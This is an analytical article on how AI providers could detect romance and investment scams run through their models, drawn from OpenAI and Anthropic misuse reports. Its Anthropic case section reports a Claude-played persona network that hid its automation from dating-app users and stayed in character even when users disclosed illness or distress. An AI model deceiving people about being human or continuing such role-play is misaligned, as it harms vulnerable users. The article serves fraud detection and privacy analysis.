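# Detecting large-scale romance and investment fraud on AI services without reading every conversation

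## Relationship fraud and what an AI provider can see

In relationship fraud, also known as romance baiting or "pig butchering", a scammer builds romantic or friendly trust with a stranger over days or months and then asks for money, often for an investment that does not exist. One worker can reach many people at once. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an investigation by the Associated Press and the television programme *Frontline*, includes an account by Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, from southern India, whom traffickers took to work in a scam centre in Myanmar. He posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman named Ella. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people at once across dozens of profiles, and he had four days to make each of them fall in love. Records he smuggled out show some 50,000 targets in at least 17 countries in one month.

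Those figures describe one man, and the figure for a shift is his own recollection. The setting is well documented even if his workload was not typical, because AP also drew on tens of thousands of leaked files and on interviews with 58 victims and three dozen current and former scammers. The two numbers also measure different things. Fifty thousand people in a month is about 1,700 a day, far more than anyone could court, so most of them presumably received an opening message and little else. The work consists of sending a great many first messages and then holding a much smaller number of long conversations at once.

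The fraud reaches AI providers because the software Koorimannil used was built on American companies' AI models. A provider is a company, such as OpenAI or Google, that supplies a model through a chat product or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send text to the model and receive replies. An operator is whoever runs an account or an app on the model. A single conversation in which "Ella" asks about someone's day looks like any other flirtation, but a hundred at once under one operator look much less ordinary. The question is whether a provider can find such accounts from their usage patterns while reading little or none of what people write.

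### Three stages, mostly made of text

The fraud moves through first contact, trust-building and extraction of money. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) shows all three stages. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had banned a cluster of accounts that appeared to originate in Cambodia and whose users worked mainly in Chinese.

The scammers made first contact by commenting on other people's social media posts, some of which were months or years old. They targeted men who seemed to be over 40, often in the medical professions, and wrote a lot about golf. The comments often ended in a question, which invites an answer. Short conversational messages followed, probably in private chats.

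The scammers began building trust within days. They suggested moving to a more secure messaging app, saying that they did not trust social media or would soon be somewhere without it. The messages then became affectionate. When a target asked for photographs, the scammers made excuses. During this stage, the invented woman would mention that she had made a large sum by investing in currencies, cryptocurrency or gold on the advice of a relative in finance.

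Extraction started when the scammers pressed the target to move money into a trading app. They talked up the profits, and when the target tried to withdraw them, the scammers put up an obstacle, such as a fee the target had to pay first.

A model can write or translate nearly all of this, but its text does not supply the photographs, the voice and video calls, the fake trading platform or the movement of the money. Scammers can use other tools for some of those. *Protecting Americans from China-Linked Scam Centers* (2026), a brief from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, cites an advertisement for face-swapping software whose seller claimed to have installed it at more than 1,000 compounds. It also describes fake investment sites that let victims withdraw some "earnings" early on to reassure them.

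A provider may hold most of the conversation and still not know how it ended. OpenAI could read references to transactions of thousands of dollars but could not tell whether anyone had paid, and it did not fully know where the scammers had used the messages. The accounts translated in both directions, so the targets' replies also passed through the model, including some in which the target called it a scam or asked to be left alone. The targets had no account with OpenAI in this exchange and had not agreed to anything, but a provider that reads a scammer's traffic also reads the targets' messages.

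Translation was more common than composing new text in that case. This is consistent with what the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission concluded in March 2026, that scam centres so far use AI mainly to make human scammers more effective and only secondarily to replace them. If that is right, the traffic should still show human working patterns, such as shifts and breaks.

### What it costs

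Americans reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, about half of it ($7.9 billion) to investment scams, according to *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to Congress by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. For the same year, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) counted $8.6 billion in losses to investment fraud and $929 million to "confidence/romance" fraud. Its total for all cyber-enabled fraud was over $17.7 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. The two agencies' totals can't be added together because they overlap: IC3 contributes complaints to the FTC's database.

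Neither set of figures has a category for relationship fraud. Someone who met a romantic partner online and then lost their savings on a fake exchange may be counted under either romance or investment, and the investment total also includes schemes with no courtship. On the FBI's numbers, reported losses to relationship fraud in 2025 therefore lie somewhere between about $0.9 billion and $9.5 billion, a range too wide to be a useful estimate. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ, 2026) cites FTC data showing more than 70,000 reports of romance scams and $1.47 billion lost in 2025. It also says that romance scams cost more than any other type, but the FTC's own figure for investment scams contradicts this. In April 2025, GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, asked the agencies to agree on a common definition of scams and produce one government-wide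 estimate of the number of people affected. The FBI and the FTC raised concerns, including that their mandates differ.

Most victims never report, so estimates of total losses are very uncertain. FTC (2025), the agency's annual report on older consumers, estimates total fraud losses for 2024 using reporting rates from a study that matched customer records in nine fraud cases against complaints. About 2.0% of victims complained in cases with average losses under $1,000, and 6.7% in cases with higher average losses. Consumers reported $154 million in losses under $1,000 and $12.6 billion in larger ones. Dividing each sum by its reporting rate gives about $7.7 billion and $188 billion, and the FTC's total is $195.9 billion. If one assumes instead that everyone who lost $10,000 or more reported it, the total falls to $31.3 billion.

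The whole gap between the estimates depends on how often people with very large losses complain. The study could not determine this because none of its nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more. Relationship fraud falls in this range. An FBI agent told ICIJ that the average loss across romance scam complaints is about $20,000. The nearly $200 billion that AP attributes to the FTC is the top of the 2024 range and covers all fraud.

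The newest official estimate for 2025 covers only people aged 60 and over. They reported losing about $3 billion to fraud, but the FTC puts the true cost between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion, according to *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026). An unofficial estimate from the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, puts losses for people of all ages at $148.2 billion in 2025, more than seven times what people reported to the FBI (*Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes*, 2026). The reported sums are best treated as minimums, and the true total for relationship fraud is unknown.

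### Chat accounts and API accounts

The kind of account determines what a provider can count. A chat account, such as a ChatGPT subscription, normally belongs to one person who types into a website or an app. The provider holds the sign-up details, stores the conversations so the user can return to them, and gives each conversation its own identifier. Conversations are easy to count, but the count can differ from the number of targets. A scam worker might open a new conversation for every target, or paste messages from thirty targets into one conversation and ask for translations.

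An API account has more layers. An organisation, called the operator, signs up, pays and creates one or more keys, secret strings that its software attaches to every request. The software usually sends a system prompt too, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model. A furniture shop's system prompt might tell the model to answer questions about deliveries, while a fraud group's might contain a persona's name, job, hobbies and supposed luck with investments. The end users are the people who use the operator's app. The provider often knows little about them, because requests tend to come from the operator's server rather than anyone's phone, and they carry a label for each end user only if the operator includes one.

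Relationship fraud fits this structure awkwardly. When a scam worker uses an app that drafts replies, the worker is the end user. When the software answers targets by itself, the target's messages arrive where an end user's normally would, and the target does not know a model is involved.

Counting parallel conversations is also harder here. Many APIs keep no memory between requests, so the operator's software resends the whole history each time someone adds a line. For example, if the system prompt is 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and each exchange adds 60, the first request carries 560 tokens and the twentieth carries 1,700. The twenty requests total 22,600 tokens, though the conversation is only 1,700 tokens long, including the system prompt. Total token volume therefore overstates the length of long conversations. The number of requests is no better guide, because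 2,000 requests in a shift could be 100 conversations of twenty exchanges each or 2,000 unrelated questions.

A provider can sometimes tell these apart from request lengths and times alone, because successive requests in one conversation get longer step by step, but the pattern is hard to see when a hundred conversations are interleaved. More exactly, software can check whether a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one and then adds a little. That requires the text itself, or a fingerprint computed from it, so it goes beyond traffic records. Both methods fail when the operator sends one isolated line for translation, and both are less reliable when the operator's software drops old messages to save money, as many lawful apps do. Some APIs can store the history on the provider's side, which gives each conversation an identifier and makes counting conversations about as easy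 as in a chat product.

### Five degrees of looking

A provider that wants to find fraud can look more or less closely. From the least to the most intrusive, it can use:

1. Account and payment records: who signed up, from which network address, with which card, and which other accounts share those details.
2. Traffic volume and timing: how many requests arrive, how long they are, at what hours, and how many conversations seem to run in parallel.
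3. Derived signals: software processes the text and produces a score, a label or a short summary for a conversation or an account, and staff see only that output.
4. Aggregate summaries: software sorts many conversations into groups and describes each group, and staff read the descriptions.
5. The text itself, read by a person.

Account records and traffic make up the usage pattern, which a provider can know without accessing the content. Derived signals and everything after them come from the content. The order of the middle items is debatable. Staff learn more about what people discuss from an aggregate summary, but a derived score is tied to one account, whose owner might reasonably mind the score more.

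A provider that promises to find fraud "without reading everything" can still have software process every conversation and have people read the few that the software picks out. Taken literally, the promise rules out only having people read every conversation, which no large provider could staff anyway.

People disagree about whether scanning by software counts as reading. Some say it does not, because no human learns anything from a score and the model has to process every word to answer anyway. Others reply that the second pass has a different purpose. The user asked for an answer, not an assessment, and an assessment can lead to them losing their account or to a stranger reading their messages. A scanner built to look for fraud can also be switched to look for something else without users noticing. If one accepts this reply, only methods limited to account records and traffic avoid reading,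 and the exact method of counting API conversations counts as reading. Privacy law has its own rules on scanning, which may not match either view.

The provider will make mistakes however closely it looks, and three terms help describe them. The base rate is the share of all accounts that are fraudulent, precision is the share of flagged accounts that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of fraudulent accounts that are flagged. Suppose 10 of 10,000 accounts are fraudulent, a base rate of 0.1%, and a detector flags 50 accounts, including 8 of the 10 fraudulent ones. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 16%. The other 42 flagged accounts are false positives, which belong to people who did nothing wrong.

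## A network of dating apps run on Claude, April 2026

In 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, banned the accounts of a China-based studio it calls GTG-15001. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on eight months of such cases, describes more than 20 dating apps that the studio built with Claude and then filled with personas that Claude played. The studio advertised the service as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas exchanged roughly 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people.

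### Charging by the message

The studio aimed the apps at people in the United States. About three in four of the profiles users swiped through were AI personas and the rest were real people, with no way to tell which were which. Each message and match used up part of a quota, which users refilled with coins they bought in the app. The studio's servers also generated fake likes and profile visitors, presumably to bring users back.

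In the Cambodian case that OpenAI described, the scammers courted a target first and asked for money later. Here the app charged targets by meter during the courtship, so no persona had to ask for money. A scanner that looks for investment tips or pleas for cash would have found little.

Neither the total nor the typical loss is known. 林 (2026) points out in the Taiwanese news article *AI交友App詐騙* that the 25,000 are people who chatted, so the figure doesn't show how many paid. The Chinese news report *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (凤凰网科技, 2026) adds that Anthropic didn't give total losses, the users' ages or sexes, or the studio's name.

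Dating apps filled with fake accounts are older than today's language models. *Dating with Scambots* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) searched 2.5 million Android apps and found 967 that charged people to chat with accounts that were mostly chatbots. Those bots worked from templates, and their chats had three telltale signs: replies ignored the question, two "women" sent the same line in the same minute, and every account went quiet once the user had paid. A model that can hold a conversation removes the first two signs, and an operator who charges by the message has no reason to let the chat stop. Anthropic compares the studio to a smaller case from 2025, a Telegram bot that wrote dating messages for other scammers.

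### Paid humans and other companies' models

Claude could not appear on a video call, so the studio recruited people who could. They joined by invitation and were paid for each message, video call and follow-back on social media. The studio used them mainly to pass the checks a doubtful user might set. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026) also describes them as hired mainly for video calls. As 林 observes, such a call proves only that somebody took part in it, and does not show who writes the messages the rest of the time.

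The workers sent some of their messages by tapping one of three replies, which a small model from another company proposed for each person they matched with. The tap overrode any reply that Claude was preparing for the same conversation. The studio also used non-Anthropic models to score faces for attractiveness, moderate photos and voice recordings, and make the pictures for the personas' profiles.

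Each provider therefore saw only part of the operation. Anthropic had the long conversations, the supplier of the small model had short suggested replies like those a phone's messaging app offers, and the supplier of the image model had portraits. Anthropic shared its findings with the other companies, but it does not say whether any of them had already noticed a problem.

Anthropic may still have received some trace of the human workers. If the studio's software sent the whole conversation history with each request, any chat a worker had joined would include messages in the persona's voice that Claude hadn't written. Software could detect those messages by comparing fingerprints of the text. They would be weak evidence, because lawful apps also switch between models or let staff join a chat, and nothing suggests that Anthropic looked for them.

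### The traffic profile

Anthropic's totals allow some simple arithmetic.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per day | 2.36 million ÷ 14 | about 170,000, or two a second |
| Messages per persona | 2.36 million ÷ 4,700 | about 500 in two weeks, or 36 a day |
| Messages per person | 2.36 million ÷ 25,000 | at most about 94 in two weeks, or 7 a day |
| People per persona | 25,000 ÷ 4,700 | about 5 |

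The figure of 94 is an upper limit because 25,000 is a minimum. The figure of 5 is probably too low, because it counts each person once and many will have matched with several personas. The 2.36 million may also include the messages people sent, in which case Claude wrote about half of them.

Only the daily total across everything the operator runs looks like more than one person's work. Anyone could type 36 messages in an hour, and a persona with five or even twenty admirers is far less busy than Koorimannil, who recalled chatting with more than 100 people at once. A detector that looks for one implausibly busy persona would therefore miss this network.

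Even then, an honest companion app, in which people knowingly talk to an AI character, could produce the same total if it had 25,000 customers who chatted as much as these people did. Messages per person might differ somewhat, because metered pricing, unlike a flat subscription, discourages long conversations. But honest apps sell extras too: *On The Current Status Of AI Dating*, a first-hand account of several such products, describes a currency for buying clothes and items in Replika, a well-known companion app, on top of the subscription. Coins are a poor sign of fraud, and they don't pass through the model provider's systems.

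The timing of the traffic would not help much either. Most of a persona's messages are replies, so traffic should rise and fall with the American day, whether or not the American users know they are talking to an AI. A scam compound whose workers have shifts and meal breaks might produce a different pattern.

The most promising difference is how many personas each person talks to. Someone with a favourite AI companion may return to it for months, while someone on a dating app tries several matches and drops most of them. Anthropic has not published that number. An API provider can count it directly only if the operator labels its end users, and token totals are a poor substitute. With the illustrative sizes used earlier, a system prompt of 500 tokens and 60 more for each exchange, a person who has 94 exchanges with one persona generates about 315,000 tokens of input and output, while a person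 who spreads them over five personas generates about 105,000. But a legitimate app that drops old messages to save money would reduce a loyal user's total in the same way. Role-play sites with a large catalogue of characters would also have many users who switch between them.

### An ordinary-looking system prompt

Reading a conversation would not have been enough to identify the fraud. Anthropic found that the system prompt resembled one for an ordinary role-play or companion deployment, and that neither the charging nor the deception was visible in any exchange. Claude stayed in persona in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled.

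This is slightly at odds with other details Anthropic reports about the prompt. The prompt instructed the personas never to disclose that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take the conversation through a fixed sequence of stages. These instructions look damning to anyone who knows about the advertising, but it is unclear how much someone who didn't know about it could infer from them.

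The stages are very weak evidence of fraud, because games and interactive stories also develop a relationship in steps. Deflecting video calls is only slightly stronger evidence. A text-only companion app needs some answer when a user asks to see the character, and "my camera is broken" keeps the story going. An honest operator could instead have the character say that it has no camera, but many would think that spoils the fiction.

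The instruction never to disclose automation is more telling, but it is ambiguous. It may mean that the character shouldn't interrupt the story with reminders that it is software, which is harmless if the user already knows. Or it may mean that the character must deny being software even to someone who sincerely asks. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, prohibits the second. Blogger thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes the rule that Claude must never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, even while it plays another persona. Anthropic's terms for customers also forbid using Claude's output to convince people that they are communicating with a human when they are not, according to the text in *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such terms.

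A provider could therefore search system prompts for blanket instructions to hide automation. This would be less intrusive than scanning chats, because the operator writes the system prompt, which need not contain any end user's words. But a match would show only that the operator had written a bad rule. Many honest companion apps may carelessly include the same instruction, and no one has published a count of how many do.

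It is also hard for Claude to tell whether someone is asking "sincerely". A person who asks "are you real?" may be playing along if they signed up for an AI girlfriend, but means it literally if they believe they are on a dating app. Claude receives the same words in both cases, along with the system prompt but not the app's store page. Anthropic does not say how often people asked outright, or what Claude answered.

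The studio's software tracked users who had begun to suspect a bot, so the studio evidently expected this often enough to prepare for it. A provider could have software estimate, as a derived signal, the share of conversations in which users ask whether they are talking to a machine or ask for a video call. A single request would not be evidence of fraud, but a rate several times higher than on other companion apps might be strong evidence. Nobody has published these rates, so it is unknown whether they differ enough between honest and dishonest apps to be useful.

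One other sign was in Claude's reasoning, which identified the harm in a small number of the sampled cases, including exchanges where people disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Claude stayed in persona anyway. A scanner run on that reasoning could have picked up those passages, although people also tell honest companion apps about illness and distress. Anthropic does not report the sample size or the number of such cases.

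### The decisive fact was in the advertising

The role-play was deceptive because the apps promised users that they would meet real people. 林 distinguishes three services that can look alike on a phone: paid chat with a hired person, AI companions openly presented as fictional, and dating platforms where members meet each other. Much of what Claude wrote in these conversations could have appeared in an AI companion app without deceiving anyone, because customers would have known the companion was fictional.

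Anthropic's *Usage Policy* does not ban any industry outright. An earlier version, archived by Anthropic, required businesses to tell customers who talk directly to the model that it is an AI. An operator can give that notice on a sign-up screen or in a store listing, neither of which passes through the API, so a provider that finds no notice in the conversations can't conclude that users never saw one.

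The provider can still compare an app's public store listing with its system prompt without reading anyone's private messages. If the listing advertises real singles but the prompt gives the model a woman's name, age and hobbies, the provider has a strong reason to investigate. This would probably have been the most useful check in the case, but the provider would have needed to know which app the traffic belonged to.

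App store rules may make that comparison easier. Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026) reports that Apple will require an 18+ rating for dating apps and for AI companion services that offer romantic or sexual interactions, with new developer declarations due by January 2027. If developers must choose between the two categories in their declarations, a false declaration would be evidence of intent. However, the declarations go to Apple, and a developer willing to deceive its users may also be willing to deceive Apple.

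Anthropic found that this studio had already prepared for store review, with an interface that became active only while reviewers were looking and payment links that the studio could hide during review. The apps also used different internal names in their code to defeat the similarity checks that stores use to connect related apps. Hu and colleagues had relied on this kind of similarity. They filtered 2.5 million apps by keyword to 61,133, kept the 23,546 that contained payment features, grouped those by shared code and resources, and inspected samples by hand. They did this without a chat provider's logs, but they needed the app files, which a model provider normally doesn't have.

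### Throwaway organisations and resellers

The remaining signals come from the accounts. The studio used what Anthropic calls a fleet of throwaway organisations, but Anthropic does not say how many. If there were 50, for example, each would have averaged about 3,400 messages a day, which is unremarkable for a small business with a customer service bot. The provider has to link the organisations to see the traffic profile in the table.

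Several things can link them. Some accounts belonged to the studio's employees, which connects the operation to actual people. The API traffic also ran through a proxy server in the United States. The proxy would have made the operator appear to be in the same country as its end users, so a simple location check would have found nothing odd. But if many supposedly unrelated organisations send their requests through one address, the shared address links them.

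The studio obtained and rotated its access through Chinese API resellers, which let it get around Anthropic's regional restrictions. In the same report, Anthropic says such reseller networks open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards. One pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from household internet connections. A provider can check for all of these traits without reading conversations. Stolen API keys, which the networks also use, are harder to detect because the account belongs to a real company with legitimate records.

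However, reseller access is an imprecise test for fraud against lonely people, because it shows only that a customer is unauthorised, and not all unauthorised customers are defrauding anyone. The pool of nearly 5,000 accounts served Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of using Claude's answers to train its own models. Other reseller customers presumably just want help with programming in a country where they can't buy Claude. An honest Chinese studio with an openly labelled companion app for Americans might also use a reseller.

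A provider may not need to separate them, since it can ban an account for breaking the access rules without deciding whether its owner is a fraudster. Such a ban is quick and requires little proof, but when Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool, the traffic moved quickly to a second. A provider that stops at the ban also never finds out that 25,000 people were talking to its model under a false impression, so it has nothing to pass on to the app stores.

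### What Anthropic disclosed about finding the network

Anthropic does not say what first drew its attention to the studio. Its *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources as the general sources of its cases. In the report, Anthropic comes closest to an explanation when it says that the vast majority of the accounts had ties to Chinese proxy networks, and that broader measures against account abuse often disrupt such accounts. Those measures may have led investigators to the studio, or they may just as well have been removing its accounts for months without anyone knowing what the accounts were for.

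Someone did read content at some stage, because the findings draw on sampled exchanges, the system prompt and developer documentation. The documentation revealed the interface built for store reviewers. Anthropic doesn't say how it obtained these documents, but they most likely passed through Claude while the studio was using it to build the apps. If so, Anthropic learned from the coding sessions what it couldn't see in the romantic conversations, and it would have had only some plausible role-play and a set of suspicious accounts if the studio had programmed with another company's model.

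Anthropic has also not published how long the apps had been running before it banned the accounts in April, or how many honest companion apps its investigators examined. The number of honest apps matters most for judging a detector, because without it nobody can calculate the precision of whatever method found this network.

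## Scam compounds using ordinary ChatGPT accounts

The studio behind the dating apps was a software business that hired a few people. But in most of the relationship fraud OpenAI has exposed, scam workers in offices paste a target's message into ChatGPT and paste the answer back into WhatsApp or Telegram.

Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan who had accepted a job in Bangkok, says kidnappers seized him at the airport and took him to KK Park, a guarded compound in Myanmar. In *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, he recalls a large room with hundreds of forced workers at desktop computers, many of them using the free version of ChatGPT. He posed as a Texan cattle rancher or an Alabama soybean producer and wrote to American estate agents. His bosses expected him to keep at least ten conversations going and to persuade two agents a day to deposit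 money. Reuters couldn't verify every detail, but the outline of his account matched what about a dozen other forced workers had told it.

An account like his shows few measurable signs of fraud. It has no payment card attached. Assuming ten conversations with ten exchanges in each and a translation in both directions, he would send 200 short requests in a shift, and a customer service agent working in a foreign language could easily send as many. The room is easier to notice because hundreds of accounts may share one network address. But accounts in a university or a call centre also share an address, and a VPN would hide it anyway.

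### Translated conversations, 2025

The Cambodian romance-baiting cluster described earlier used ChatGPT mostly to translate short messages between Chinese and Japanese or English. When its users wanted new text, they sometimes gave ChatGPT a long biography of the invented woman, which typically mentioned that she dabbled in online investment. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) doesn't give the number of accounts or targets.

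The same report covers a second group, also apparently in Cambodia, that translated between Urdu and English for a "task" scam. In a task scam, the target gets a fake job and must then pay to withdraw the earnings. The scam involved no romance, but the group divided the work in a similar way. A "recruiter" persona made first contact, then a "mentor" persona took over and generated more of the traffic.

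OpenAI's *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025) describes another task scam, in which ChatGPT users worked between Chinese and at least six other languages. They typically alternated between translating an incoming message into Chinese and translating a reply out of it. The routine messages that opened each chat on WhatsApp or Telegram did not appear to come from ChatGPT. The scammers didn't need a model for these, because everybody received much the same ones. Similarly, a model can write a cold-call text message once, and a scammer can send it to thousands of phones. Contacting the 50,000 people whom Koorimannil targeted in a month might therefore have left almost no trace with a provider, but the conversations that followed would have left one.

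By October 2025 OpenAI was reporting scam networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, all disrupted within three months. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Cambodian group that invited people into WhatsApp groups where half a dozen accounts were already chatting about investments. One account posed as an expert and the others as investors with varying degrees of confidence. The scammers had translated the entire conversation from Chinese as a single block, so a detector that counts parallel threads would have found only one thread. The report doesn't include the number of people any of these networks targeted.

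### "Date Bait", February 2026

A year after the first romance-baiting case, OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer that together ran a partly automated fraud against Indonesian men. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) calls the operation "Date Bait" and describes it as very likely based in Cambodia.

The scammers used their ChatGPT accounts to write ads for a fake dating and escort service called "Klub Romantis". They paid to run the ads on social media, targeting men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads linked to a chatbot told to play a flirtatious receptionist. It asked each man to choose from a menu of women and types of relationship, then sent him to Telegram with a tracking link and a promotional code.

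On Telegram, receptionist personas continued the conversation, partly through the API and partly through scam workers using ChatGPT. The messages became more romantic and sexually explicit, and the personas then invited the man to join one of two fake dating platforms. The platforms displayed "available girls" and a feed of AI-generated announcements congratulating fictitious clients on their prizes.

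Once a target trusted the receptionist, a human "mentor" took over, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed him to complete a series of paid "missions". He might have to put down a deposit on a hotel room, back one of the women in a contest or pay for a VIP card, and each mission cost more than the last. Finally the scammers invented a large fee and tried to collect what they called the "kill". Judging by the messages they pasted into ChatGPT, they blocked a target and marked the case as closed once he had paid as much as he could.

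OpenAI reproduces one letter demanding 20.5 million rupiah to correct a fictitious data error. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but at roughly 17,000 rupiah to the dollar it is about $1,200.

The other figures are also uncertain. OpenAI first says that the group was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month. Later it says that the scammers' inputs, its main source of evidence, suggest hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day, but that it could not verify either claim. The figures are at least compatible. If the group took in $3,000 a day and had 300 paying victims a month, the average loss was $300, which is plausible if many men bought a VIP card and few paid the final fee. But scam workers with quotas have a reason to exaggerate in reports to their supervisors, so a provider that relies on those reports may overestimate the fraud.

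Neither type of account would have stood out by its traffic. The receptionist presumably had many short conversations that ended once the man had his Telegram link, as would a chatbot that screens customers for a sales team. The mentors' messages, which brought in the money, reached ChatGPT as translation and drafting requests. OpenAI doesn't explain how it connected the two types of account. A shared payment card or network address could have linked them without anyone reading the conversations. The scammers had also asked ChatGPT for help integrating the OpenAI API, and anyone who read that request would have known to look for an API customer.

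### Poipet and the back office

The network in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (31 July 2026) very likely originated in Cambodia and probably operated in or around Poipet, a city that public reporting has repeatedly linked to scam compounds. It ran investment, romance, gambling and police impersonation scams at the same time. Some users courted targets with dating personas before bringing up cryptocurrency or gold, while others told people that they owed fines for serious crimes. Users also generated images of passports, legal notices and trading screens. The estimate is again hundreds of targets, based on the scammers' own communications. These also mentioned losses of thousands of dollars, which OpenAI could not verify.

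A scanner looking for courtship would have missed much of this, but the users also used ChatGPT for administrative work. They used it to keep records of workers' debts, salary deductions, disciplinary fines and loan repayments, and to translate discussions of visa overstays and recruitment incentives. They also used it to make ads for "chatter" jobs in Poipet that promised flights, meals and work permits. The group aimed these ads at people in India, according to The Record's *OpenAI: Cambodian scam centers used ChatGPT to lure Indian nationals*.

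The earlier cases contain similar material. The Myanmar centre in the October 2025 report used ChatGPT to organise schedules, allocate desks and dormitory places and manage its accounts, and some users asked about the criminal penalties for online scams. In "Date Bait", users translated messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and one gave his occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. Users also tracked the performance of departments such as "Lead Generation" and "Reception Team". Daily reports listed each victim's identity and status, the staff assigned to him and his "kill" value, the amount the scammers estimated they could take in the final extraction.

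The reports to supervisors are better evidence than the romantic messages because they have to state who is paying and how much money is left, while messages to targets have to look innocent. The dating studio's documentation was likewise more revealing than its personas' conversations. Covert propaganda groups also expose themselves through internal documents. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to polish work reports, which revealed the group's security concerns.

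Almost none of this shows up in a usage pattern. A provider could see that an account sends hundreds of short requests and one long one every evening, but a small import business that translates its emails and then writes up the day's sales might do the same. The provider could also see working hours. Detecting a language pair such as Chinese and Indonesian requires access to the text, but software can identify the languages and keep nothing else, so this is one of the least intrusive derived signals. The "kill" values, the fines, the man's stated occupation and the job ads are all content.

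Even the content needs interpretation, because legitimate businesses can produce similar records. A fruit farm that employs migrants may allocate beds, deduct loan repayments from wages and translate questions about visas. A cruise line has departments, quotas and staff who share no common language. The combination of such records with fake personas or payments from strangers would distinguish a scam compound. A daily list of named people with a "kill" value beside each is close to conclusive by itself, but a group could easily give that column a less revealing name.

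Scanning for back-office work would also intrude on privacy. To find the compounds, software would have to look through every honest employer's notes on staff debts, discipline and immigration status. Many people would rather have software read their romantic messages, even though scanning for back-office work concentrates on what account holders write about their own business.

### How the investigations began

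OpenAI names the starting point in only some of its scam cases.

| Case and date of publication | How it began, if known | Number of targets |
|---|---|---|
| Romance baiting, Cambodia, February 2025 | Not stated; OpenAI later informed Meta | Not given |
| Urdu–English task scam, February 2025 | Tip from Meta | Not given |
| "Wrong Number", June 2025 | Apparently a scam text sent to an OpenAI investigator | Not given |
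| WhatsApp investment groups, October 2025 | Not stated, but an investigator received one of the texts | Not given |
| Myanmar scam centre, October 2025 | Not stated | Not given |
| "Date Bait", February 2026 | Not stated | Hundreds at a time, unverified |
| Poipet, July 2026 | Lead from WhatsApp | Hundreds in total, unverified |

Two of the seven began with a tip from Meta or its subsidiary WhatsApp. One, and possibly a second, began when scammers texting random numbers reached a professional scam investigator. OpenAI attributes none of the seven to an unusual traffic pattern.

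Other companies are well placed to supply leads. In the first half of 2025, WhatsApp used its own detection methods to ban more than 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres, according to Meta's *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* (2025). Meta also says that scammers move targets between services so that each company sees only part of the scam. In a Cambodian operation that Meta and OpenAI disrupted together, scammers used ChatGPT to write the first text message, which linked to WhatsApp, and then moved the conversation to Telegram, where they told targets to like TikTok videos. The details, including a scooter-rental scheme, closely match "Wrong Number".

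A lead reduces how much a provider has to read. The provider may only need to look for a particular email address or phone number, instead of searching all its accounts for something that looks like fraud. In a phishing case in the October 2025 report, the address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages, and a provider can make that match from registration records alone. Other leads, such as the fake employers' names that recurred across many "Wrong Number" conversations, require a search of what people wrote. OpenAI doesn't say what WhatsApp's lead in the Poipet case contained.

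Leads also go from AI companies to social networks. Meta's *Cracking Down on Organized Crime Behind Scam Centers* (2024) says that Meta began investigating the first Cambodian compound on information from OpenAI, which had already detected and disrupted the group's use of its models. Meta then concluded that the compound was newly set up. This is the best evidence in the record that an AI provider can find relationship fraud before a social network does. It doesn't show that a provider can do so from usage alone, because neither company has said what first alerted OpenAI to the group.

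In "Peer Review", an unrelated surveillance case in its February 2025 report, OpenAI noted that the accounts were active during mainland Chinese business hours, that the volume and variety of requests suggested that people were typing them by hand, and that several people may have shared one account. These usage patterns helped to show who the users were and how they worked, but OpenAI doesn't say that it found the accounts through them.

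The October 2025 report also says that OpenAI looks at patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions, because whether a request to translate a text or build a website is innocent depends on its context. "Behaviour" in these reports includes what people ask for, and every scam case describes the text in detail, so this statement does not support detection without content.

OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, so the published cases don't prove that usage patterns are useless. Between February 2024 and October 2025 it reported more than 40 networks of all kinds, but it may also have closed many scam accounts automatically, for a stolen card or a suspicious registration, without anyone learning enough to write a case study. Cases built on reading conversations also make better stories than those built on timestamps. Companies have good reason not to disclose the signals that work,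 because scammers read the reports.

Selection also makes the back-office evidence look stronger than it is. A group that keeps its list of victims in a spreadsheet, away from ChatGPT, is less likely to be caught and appear in a report, so we can't tell from the published cases what share of compounds use a chatbot for administration. Like Anthropic, OpenAI doesn't publish how many honest accounts its investigators examined, or how often they mistook an honest user for a scammer, for example someone who had pasted in a scam message to ask about it.

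Content appears to have provided most of the visible evidence confirming these cases. Outside leads started at least two of them, and the contribution of usage patterns is unknown.

### Account holders who are captives
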